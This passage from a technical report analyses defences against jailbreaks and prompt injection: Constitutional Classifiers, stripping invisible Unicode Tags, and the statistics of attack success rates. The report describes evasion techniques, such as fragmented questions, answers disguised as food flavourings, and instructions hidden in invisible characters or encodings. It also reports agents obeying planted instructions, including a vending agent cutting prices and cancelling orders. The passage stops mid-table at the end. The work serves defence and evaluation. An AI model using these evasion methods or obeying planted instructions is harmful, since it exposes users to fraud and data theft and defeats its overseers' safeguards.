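The best published results for guard classifiers come from Anthropic, which built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. A language model uses the list to write thousands of harmless and harmful examples. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the resulting text.

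The first system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier updated its score with every token, so it could stop an answer midway. The input classifier also learned to block attempts to set up a private code with the model, because the output classifier received only the output and might not be able to decode the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which was too much for practical use.

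The researchers then retrained the system with many more examples of permitted content and reset its thresholds. Automated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and under 5% of the time with the retrained classifiers. These attacks included ciphers, translations and methods absent from the classifiers' training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

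This is strong evidence that a classifier can handle many changes to a text with a tolerable rate of false alarms. But the classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far more capable model than the small detectors that Hackett and colleagues tested. They also had the narrow task of catching requests such as questions about making nerve agents, which are rare in ordinary traffic. A filter for hidden instructions has to deal with harmless documents that are full of sentences that look like instructions.

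### Judging an answer together with its question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the first system. Attackers split a forbidden question into fragments, scattered them through harmless material such as computer code, and had the model reassemble them. They also had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. An output classifier would find only a text about flavourings, because the explanation of the substituted names was in the question.

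The successor therefore uses an "exchange" classifier, which checks the answer against the question as the model writes. This required more computation, so Anthropic added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the protected model's internal activity.

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by paying people to attack each system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

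| System | Computing cost relative to first system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the fall in the compute the classifiers need. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. The reduction is about a third if the baseline is instead the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

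The gain in robustness is less certain. The vulnerability rates are based on 13 successful attacks on the first system, two on the exchange classifier, five on the two-stage system and one on the final system. With so few successes, chance could explain much of the difference, and the target questions and payments also changed between some of the tests. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the paid programme also found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

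The probe can also help narrow the gap in ability between a filter and a model. A separate classifier has to decode a disguised request by itself and may fail where the larger model succeeds. The probe uses the larger model's internal activity, so it can draw on whatever that model has already decoded. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, it did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, with almost no extra computation. The two made different mistakes, and together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone.

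Anthropic trained this probe to detect weapons content, not planted instructions. A probe for injections would have to detect that the model was about to follow an instruction from a source without authority, and the weapons results do not show whether a probe can do this.

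## Cleaning the text before it is screened

Input cleaning removes disguises from text before a guard classifier screens it, so the classifier doesn't have to recognise them. The cleaning software follows fixed rules, which take far less computation than running a larger classifier. It looks for unusual characters, then deletes them or replaces them with standard ones. The model receives exactly the string that the classifier screened.

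### The word "funding" in a phishing email

In September, Microsoft (2026) reported finding phishing emails about business loans in which the word "funding" had an invisible character from the Unicode Tags block between "fun" and "ding". Recipients saw an ordinary word, but a keyword filter searching for "funding" found no match unless it first deleted the invisible character. Like a lookalike letter, the inserted character can also mislead a classifier, because the tokenizer splits the word into unfamiliar pieces.

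These emails contained no message to an AI. The sender used a single invisible character as a separator, whereas a hidden instruction may consist entirely of such characters. Cleaning has to deal with both, and the order of the steps affects them differently:

| Order of steps | Suspicious word split by a Tag | Whole instruction written in Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the raw text, clean it, pass on the cleaned text | Filter may miss the word, and the model receives it whole | Filter may miss the instruction, but the model never receives it |
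| Clean a copy for the filter, pass on the raw text | Filter can match the word | Filter receives no trace of the instruction, and the model receives all of it |
| Clean the text, screen it, pass on the same text | Filter can match the word | Neither receives the instruction |

In the first order, the filter lets the suspicious word through before the cleaning software repairs it. In the second, the filter checks a text that the model never reads.

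Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and extract the words from it with optical character recognition. This works well against phishing, because the picture contains what the recipient will see. It would not protect an assistant that receives the raw text, because the picture leaves out any invisible instruction.

The order also matters within the cleaning step. An old draft standard from the IETF, an internet standards body, calls for replacing or deleting certain characters, then normalising the text, and finally checking for prohibited characters, including tags. Deletion has to come before normalisation because an invisible character between a letter and a separately stored accent can stop the two from combining.

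### Three months of split words

Microsoft found the emails with a search rule it had written to detect prompt injection. On 8 February 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and on 11 February more than 2.3 million. Weekday volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and had fallen by about 80% by late March. It dropped sharply again after 15 May. The emails nearly stopped on weekends, which suggests scheduled bulk mailing.

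TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* says Microsoft gives two conflicting peak dates, 11 and 26 February. The chart with the earlier peak covers only the week before and the week after the surge began, so both dates can be right.

TNW also concludes that the evasion failed. Over 99% of the messages triggered protections that did not depend on detecting the Tags, such as checks on links and the sender's reputation. This is good evidence that a filter with many layers can still catch messages that one layer misses. But Microsoft did not compare these emails with identical ones without Tags, so the figure does not show whether the split words fooled the text classifiers. On the busiest day, the rest could have been as many as 23,700 messages, though the rule for Tags may have caught those. An assistant that reads an uploaded file may have no sender or link history to check.

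The sender relayed the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives a message the same verdict with or without invisible characters, which is the result cleaning is meant to produce. The platform had still relayed millions of these emails. A consistent verdict does not help if the filter would also have passed the plain version. ActiveCampaign may also have tested a newer system than the one it was running in February.

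### What standard normalisation changes

Unicode often has more than one way to store what a reader would consider the same character. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms that remove such differences. NFC and NFD change only sequences that should always look the same. For example, "Ç" can be stored as one character or as a C followed by a cedilla. NFC uses the single character, and NFD uses the pair. NFKC and NFKD also replace variants that may look different, such as full-width letters, superscripts and the joined "fi" in some printed books.

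| Feature of the text | NFC and NFD | NFKC and NFKD |
|---|---|---|
| Accents stored in different ways | Made consistent | Made consistent |
| Full-width letters, superscripts, joined letters | Unchanged | Replaced with ordinary characters |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero-width characters and Unicode Tags | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Base64, or digits in place of letters | Unchanged | Unchanged |

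A company that applies only standard normalisation will therefore still send the split version of "funding" to its filter. The Unicode Consortium defines a separate operation, NFKC_Casefold, that deletes invisible characters, but it is meant for comparing identifiers, such as variable names in a program. It also removes the difference between capital and small letters, so its output is a poor replacement for a document the model has to read.

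Normalisation also keeps accents, so it does not turn "fúnding" into "funding". A separate step could remove them, but it would misspell many words in French or Vietnamese.

The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly, because they can erase distinctions that carry meaning. For instance, 10⁵ becomes 105, so an assistant summarising a physics paper would receive the wrong figure. Joining two normalised strings can also produce an unnormalised one, so a program should normalise the text after assembling it.

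### Invisible characters that people need

Deleting every invisible character would remove Unicode Tags and zero-width codes, but it would also damage ordinary writing. In several Indian scripts, a mark called a virama shows that a consonant has no vowel after it. The Unicode Consortium explains that writers can request a shortened "half-form" of the consonant by putting a zero-width joiner after the virama, or usually keep the virama visible by using a zero-width non-joiner instead. Without these characters, the word may look different on screen.

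Many emoji also depend on joiners. The emoji for a woman astronaut consists of a woman, a joiner and a rocket, so deleting the joiner leaves a woman next to a rocket. The Welsh flag emoji is a black flag followed by Tags that spell a code for Wales. If a program deletes the Tags, only the black flag remains.

Unicode also has characters that separate a phrase from a note attached to it. The Unicode Consortium warns that deleting these characters but leaving the notes can make the text unreadable or reverse its meaning. A program should either keep the characters or delete the notes as well.

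A model may still understand a Hindi word with a missing joiner. The loss matters more when the assistant edits and returns a document, because the author gets back altered spelling. A narrower rule would keep Tags only in recognised flags, and joiners only next to letters or emoji that use them. It would do less damage, but an attacker might still encode a message in the joiners it allows.

### Stripping, flagging and rejecting

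Stripping deletes the hidden characters and lets the user carry on, but if the software keeps no record, it also destroys the evidence that someone tried to hide something. FireTail (2026), which sells monitoring for AI systems, recommends inspecting the raw bytes of every input because standard logs show only the visible text. A cleaning program can save the original text, or at least record a warning, before it deletes anything.

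Software could also convert Tags into the ordinary letters they correspond to, so that a filter could read a hidden sentence. But if the model also received the converted text, the cleaning would have given it the hidden instruction in ordinary letters. Converted text is useful as an extra copy for the filter, provided that the filter also screens the version the model will receive.

Flagging leaves the decision to another program or a person. Microsoft considers Tags a strong warning sign because ordinary email seldom contains them. But the first version of its rule kept matching emails with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining matches were harmless, and many came from email security systems or researchers forwarding test messages. During the phishing campaign, however, phishing emails made up about 96% of matches.

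Rejection means refusing the whole input. In a draft internet standard, Saint-Andre describes a strict version called an "inclusion model", in which a program lists the characters it allows and forbids all others. This is practical for a username or an account number, but an assistant that accepts documents in many languages would need a very long list that includes the joiners.

For general documents, the best default is probably to strip most invisible characters and record that they were there. Rejecting documents that contain them would turn away people who had unknowingly copied a stray character.

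### Encodings that no list covers

Unicode has a finite number of invisible characters, so a program can list them. Someone has to maintain the list because the Unicode Consortium does not guarantee that the set of default-ignorable characters will stay the same. Microsoft warns that filters may handle zero-width spaces but overlook Tags characters, which spammers have used less often.

No comparable list could cover encodings in visible characters. Base64 and ROT13 turn English text into other keyboard characters, which none of the four normalisation forms change. Replacing each letter of the alphabet with another allows up to 26! different codes, or about 4 × 10²⁶. An attacker can also invent a code and explain it to the model in the same message.

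A filter can still try the most common decoders and screen each result, but the work grows quickly if an attacker may have encoded the text twice. Ten decoders produce ten new strings in the first round and 100 more in the second, so the filter has to screen 111 strings including the original. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless strings, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n strings is

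1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1%, the rate is 10.5% after one round of decoding (11 strings) and 67% after two (111 strings). Real rates would differ, because most decoders turn ordinary text into gibberish, and a program could discard the unreadable results before screening. Looking for text that resembles an encoding would also cause false alarms, since harmless emails and computer code contain many random-looking strings, such as tracking codes in links.

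### Which developers remove the characters

A model developer could delete Tags for all its customers at once. After the 2024 Copilot flaw, researchers recommended that Microsoft stop Copilot from interpreting or displaying Tags, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot could have been hacked by some very low-tech methods*.

Viktor Markopoulos tested assistants for FireTail in 2025. Cyber Security News reports that the three that resisted, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, appeared to delete the Tags. FireTail told Google about the problem in Gemini on 18 September 2025. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, Google declined to act, saying that this was social engineering and therefore the user's responsibility.

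Google is right about some of the consequences. In one of FireTail's examples, hidden text makes Gemini add a scam link to a summary, and the user still has to click it. But users can hardly be responsible for checking text their screens don't display, and they may trust a link more when it comes from their own assistant.

In January 2026, FireTail published a test of a closely related method that hides text in emoji. The method worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant.

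The August 2026 results of Aiersilan and colleagues suggest that Gemini and Grok were still receiving Tags. They also cast doubt on the idea that Anthropic deletes these characters, because Claude Opus 5 summarised the hidden instructions, so it must have received them. Its resistance in that case came from the model's own behaviour. Deletion better explains the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

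A company that builds a product on one of these models therefore cannot count on the model's developer to clean the text, but it can clean the text itself, as Microsoft recommends for any email that an AI assistant will process.

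## How resistance is measured

A company that cleans its own input still has to test whether hidden instructions get past all its defenses. Testers usually report an attack success rate, but one model's rate can vary widely by setting. The technology news site VentureBeat found that Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 differed by an order of magnitude across four settings, including coding and web browsing.

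### What a test has to specify

A tester has to decide what the attacker can control and observe. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, the attacker could change the outside content an agent reads, but not the operator's or user's instructions. The strongest attackers also saw every tool call the agent made and could try about 250 times per task. Someone who plants a line on a web page gets much less feedback, unless they can test the attack on their own copy of the product.

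Measured resistance also depends on which attacks are used. For one test in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the security company Gray Swan started with attacks that thousands of people had refined in a public contest and, according to Anthropic, kept those that had worked on several models. The result therefore describes how the model handles strong attacks and would overstate the danger from an average one.

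An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were switched on. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. If another company built a browser agent on the same model without those safeguards, the rate would probably be closer to 8.0%.

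These percentages are shares of the attacks that the model encountered, not of all those that Anthropic planted. If a weak model gets lost, opens only 50 of 100 pages with planted instructions, and obeys the instructions on five, its rate is 10% of the attacks it encountered but 5% of all attacks. The lower figure would make the model seem more resistant only because it never reached half the attacks.

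Testers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *PISmith* (2026), a paper on an automated attack program, counts an attack on an agent as successful only if the agent chooses the right tool, fills in the right details, such as the recipient and exact amount of a transfer, and changes the test environment accordingly. A tester who only searches the reply for signs of obedience would count more successes, including some that would have harmed nobody.

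Checking the environment requires little judgement, but many tests use another language model as the grader. Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade its browser test and reports that this grader misses almost no successful attacks but sometimes counts a failed attack as a success. These false successes distort the results most when real successes are rare. If 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the grader counts all five but also counts 1% of the failures as successes, the test will show about 15 successes instead of 5. A grader that misses successes makes the model look safer than it is.

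Finally, the tester has to measure the cost to normal work, such as needless refusals.

### Controls for hidden text

A test of hidden instructions also needs a version of the document with the instruction visible and a version without it. For a gardening club's newsletter, a tester would prepare one copy with the instruction in white type, one with it in black type and one without it.

Suppose the assistant recommends the plant sale in 30% of its summaries when the line is white (hidden), 40% when it is black (visible) and 10% when it is absent. The hidden line raised the rate by 20 percentage points, because 10% of summaries would have recommended the sale anyway. The line was also less effective hidden than visible. If the white line had worked more often than the black one, hiding it would have defeated some safeguard that works on visible text.

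Tests that use encoded text or invisible characters need an additional copy of the input that contains the same kind of characters but no hidden instruction, because a filter or model may react to the strange characters regardless of their meaning.

*CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test of coding agents, includes 35 cases with a planted instruction and 10 without. The testers use the 10 cases without one to count false alarms, and they report none for any model.

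### Missed, obeyed, completed

A hidden instruction causes harm only if the filter misses it, the model obeys it and the resulting action goes through. Each step has its own success rate, and many published figures cover only one step. Hackett and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as successful if the filter missed it, while Graves's Reverse CAPTCHA experiment measured whether models obeyed.

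The rates for the filter and the model combine as follows:

P(missed and obeyed) = P(missed) × P(obeyed given missed).

The last term is the share of *missed* instructions that the model obeys, which may be very different from the share of all instructions that it obeys. For example, a tester might plant 1,000 instructions, half in plain words and half in an obscure encoding. The filter and the model both handle plain words well and the encoding poorly. Within each half, the model obeys the instructions the filter missed as often as the ones the filter caught.

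| | Plain words | Encoded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Filter misses | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Model obeys when no filter is running | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Filter misses and model obeys | 20 | 9 | 29 |

The filter misses 500 of the 1,000 instructions (50%), and the model obeys 29 of those 500 (5.8%), so 2.9% of all instructions get past both. Without the filter, the model obeys 21% of all instructions. Multiplying 50% by 21% gives 10.5%, which is too high because most of what the filter misses is encoded text that the model cannot use either.

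At the third step, if a check on actions blocks 20 of the 29 attacks, the other nine cause harm, and the rate for completed harm is 0.9%. A company could truthfully report 50%, 21%, 2.9% or 0.9% for this one test.

Multiplying separately measured failure rates for the filter and the model can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the filter misses 10% of hidden instructions and the model obeys 10%. The product is 1%, but if both fail on the same instructions, perhaps because these read like an ordinary part of the task, the true rate is 10%.

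Multiplying rates from different studies is even less reliable because, besides this overlap, the studies usually differ in their attacks, their models and what they count as success. To get the combined rate, a tester has to run the filter and the model on the same instructions and record both results for each one.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

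1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder reports that in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts, and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

The most likely reason is that the scenarios differed in difficulty. The 4.7% is an average, and some scenarios may be easy to attack while others are nearly impossible. The easy ones fall within the first few attempts. After that, further attempts go mostly into scenarios where the attacker has little chance. A simple invented mixture comes very close to the reported figures. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the rest:

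| Attempts | Formula, same 4.7% everywhere | Formula, mixed scenarios | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

This does not prove that 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable. Other mixtures would fit about as well, including some in which several thousand attempts would break the difficult scenarios.

The success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for many. A 4.7% rate could mean that attacks always work in 4.7% of scenarios and never in the others, in which case 100 attempts achieve no more than one. It could also mean that each attempt has a 4.7% chance of working in every scenario, in which case at least one of 100 independent attempts almost always succeeds. A company whose attackers can try repeatedly needs the rate measured over a realistic number of attempts.

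An attacker who learns from failures could in principle succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p would rise with each attempt. Anthropic's system card also covers a coding test with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that revises its attacks as it goes. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, Shade succeeded in 0.3% of cases with one attempt and 10.0% within 200 attempts, compared with the formula's prediction of about 45%. Differences between scenarios seem to have lowered the 200-attempt rate more than Shade's revisions raised it.

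The gap is in the same direction but smaller for a newer model, Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, while the formula predicts about 3% within 15.

Small tests can produce strange results when the attacker gets many attempts. Anthropic also had Shade attack Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model operated a computer. Safeguards lowered the success rate on one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. These last two percentages match 12 and 13 out of 14, so the test probably had only 14 scenarios, and the attack succeeded in one more of them with safeguards than without. A difference that small is no reason to think the safeguards helped the attacker.

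### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks written in advance, while in an adaptive test the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. Anthropic warns in its system card that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fail against new ones.

He and colleagues tested several hardened models against static and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments. The static test used five kinds of prewritten attack. The adaptive tests used two search programs, TAP and GENETIC, in which one language model rewrites an attack and another scores how close it came to working. In the table, Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and PIPETTE are methods of training a model to resist injections.

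| Model and training | Static attacks, average | TAP | GENETIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.43% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.52% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.48% | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.24% | 5% | 10% |

SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good on Qwen3.6-27B in the static test, but GENETIC broke 12 of 40 tasks with SecOPD and only two with PIPETTE.

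Adaptation is not the only cause of the jump from static to adaptive rates. The search programs had up to 250 attempts per task, while each static attack had one. The researchers also ran the searches on just 40 tasks, chosen because static attacks had already worked on them against an undefended model, Qwen3-4B, while the static rates cover 420 tasks. He and colleagues therefore call the adaptive figures a stress test, not an estimate for all tasks.

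An "adaptive" attacker can be one who knows how the defence works or one who keeps revising an attack after each failure. TAP and GENETIC revised their attacks but used their standard prompts, which contained no information about PIPETTE. The low attack success rates against PIPETTE therefore do not show how it would fare against someone who had studied it. The language model that wrote the attacks was also small (4 billion parameters), and a more capable one might succeed more often.

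### No successes in 720 runs

Auto Mode lets Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, act without asking the user to approve each step. A classifier checks every tool call before it runs, and probes scan outside content for planted instructions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced that Auto Mode would become the standard setting for most subscribers and reported a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs.

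Trajectory Labs built 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible and potentially harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, and the same was true of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

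The attacks could work, since 5.83% of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's own coding agent. But Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for the models in the test, so the test was static for those models.

This result also reveals little about Auto Mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the additional safeguards switched off. If this average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 runs, which left the safeguards almost nothing to stop. They missed more in other kinds of tests. In one, the classifier let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands. In another, an improved version of the classifier missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research.

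Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p it is approximately

p ≈ 3 / n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 720 independent runs, the upper bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

The ten runs of a scenario repeat the same attack on the same task. A model that resists it once will probably resist it again, so the later runs add little information. Counting each scenario as one independent trial makes n 72 and the upper bound about 4%. The right figure lies between this and the bound that treats every run as independent, and is probably nearer 4% if the runs of each scenario nearly always end the same way.

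The same arithmetic applies to other perfect scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate. CodeIPI's ten harmless cases produced no false alarms, and an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 26% on the false-alarm rate. Running the same ten cases on more models does not lower the bound for any single model.

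All these bounds apply only if future attacks resemble those in the test. On 8 August, Willison wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation of the Auto Mode test results. He doubted that any version of Auto Mode could stop, for example, an attack in which a project's instructions present a malicious software package as a routine step.

On 26 August Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had found the 2024 Copilot flaw, published an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. It began when a user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. Each step looked reasonable by itself. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he ran three variants five times each and that they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three, three and four out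 of five.

The combined total is 10 of 15 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 38% to 88%. Rehberger called his results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive". The results cover only the finished attack and exclude any earlier versions he may have tried and abandoned, so they do not show how much work a successful attack takes.

Rehberger's result is compatible with the commissioned test because Trajectory Labs measured the average over a fixed collection of attacks, while Rehberger measured one attack he had designed around this product's behaviour. For a company deciding whether to let the agent handle valuable data, his result matters more, because a determined attacker will use whatever works rather than a random sample from a benchmark. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was as designed, and that Auto Mode relies on a "best-effort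 classifier, not a security guarantee". He recommends running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access.

### Automated attackers

People skilled at finding attacks are expensive, so developers increasingly train language models to do it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one such model, which the company uses only internally and trained against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still completed their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

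OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human attackers in a copy of a contest arena that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had used to study indirect prompt injection. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human attackers did so in 13%.

This is strong evidence that testing with human attackers alone can miss many weaknesses. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because a scenario counts as broken after a single success. The result therefore depends on how many attempts each side made, which OpenAI's announcement does not report.

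GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks on a simulated copy and then used them on the live agent. The live attacks did actual harm, beyond showing that the model had followed an instruction. They cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

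OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure is not comparable with the 84%, because it is an average over individual attempts rather than a share of scenarios, and it covers direct rather than indirect injections. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low rate is weaker evidence of resistance than the same rate against an unfamiliar attacker would be.

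Even if every attempt had only a 0.05% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The differences between scenarios that held down the figures for Opus 4.5 would probably lower this one too.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Developers often report how many successful attacks their testing found. A study by He and colleagues shows why that number can mislead. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282.

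The researchers then retrained the models on each collection, either by giving them examples of correct behaviour or by rewarding them for completing the task safely. They attacked the retrained models with three methods not used in training and recorded the result of the most successful one. The table shows how many of the 40 preselected tasks were broken by that method. The last column is for the researchers' own attack program.

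| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, examples | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples | 6 | 8 | 2 |

When trained with rewards, the Qwen model that used PISmith's larger collection did worse than the one that used RL-Hammer's, at 47.5% (19 tasks) against 27.5% (11 tasks). PISmith's attacks also gave worse results in both Llama tests, but only by one or two tasks, and its Llama collection was hardly larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 attacks against 1,671). The evidence that a larger collection can do harm therefore comes mostly from the Qwen comparison. It is safer to conclude that several thousand extra attacks brought no clear benefit.

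He and colleagues attribute this at least partly to duplication. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it is rewarded for repeating the trick in new words. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy such a requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

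To examine the attacks' strategies rather than their wording, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent. They reduced these descriptions to 32 basic strategies, and another model graded how well the strategies explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 early in the run, and PISmith's stopped improving after its first stages.

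PIPETTE's attack program earns an extra reward for a working attack that the strategies found so far do not explain. Its score reached about 0.60. It collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and retraining on them gave the best result in all four tests. So a large collection is not a problem if it is varied. He et al. do not claim that duplication is the only cause. The three programs also differed in how they sampled tasks, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

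Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested, how well the agent resisted attacks over hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

### Whether the work still gets done

An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. When GENETIC attacked Qwen3.6-27B with no added defence, the attack succeeded on 28 of the 40 tasks, and the agent completed the user's request on 39. The agent therefore did both on at least 27 tasks, and a user who looked only at the result might not have noticed the attack. A high completion rate indicates safety only if the attack success rate is also low.

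An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it has stopped working. After He and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with examples based on RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed only 15.46% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 40.21%. Some of its resistance to attacks may have come from this reduced ability to complete tasks.

A filter can block attacks but also keep the agent from completing its users' tasks. Under one static attack on Qwen3-4B, Meta's detector PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, compared with 1.43% for PIPETTE. But the agent protected by PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks, while the undefended agent completed 31.90% and the one trained with PIPETTE completed 58.10%. When PromptGuard flags a document, the system discards all of it, including information the agent needs. An attacker who only wants to stop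 the work can do so by planting text that sets off the detector.

With no attack present, the agent completed 63.92% of its tasks with the PromptGuard detector and 61.86% without it. A tester who used only clean documents would therefore have found no harm to the agent's normal work.

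## What testers report for current models

Most published injection results for current models come from system cards, which report tests the developers ran or commissioned. Anthropic and OpenAI both report attack success rates there and have started to use attacks collected by Gray Swan. Two outside rankings appeared late in 2026. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker compares AI agents on 17 tests, one of them for prompt injection. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, covers injection alone. One of the detectors in the résumé study is also called PromptArmor.

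VentureBeat took the figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards, and Schneier quotes the mixed-setting results for Claude Opus 5. Most of OpenAI's figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI reports the share of attacks a model resisted, but this section gives the share that succeeded, so OpenAI's 99.79% appears here as 0.21%. "Mixed" means coding, tool use and computer control.

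| Model | Date | Tester | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
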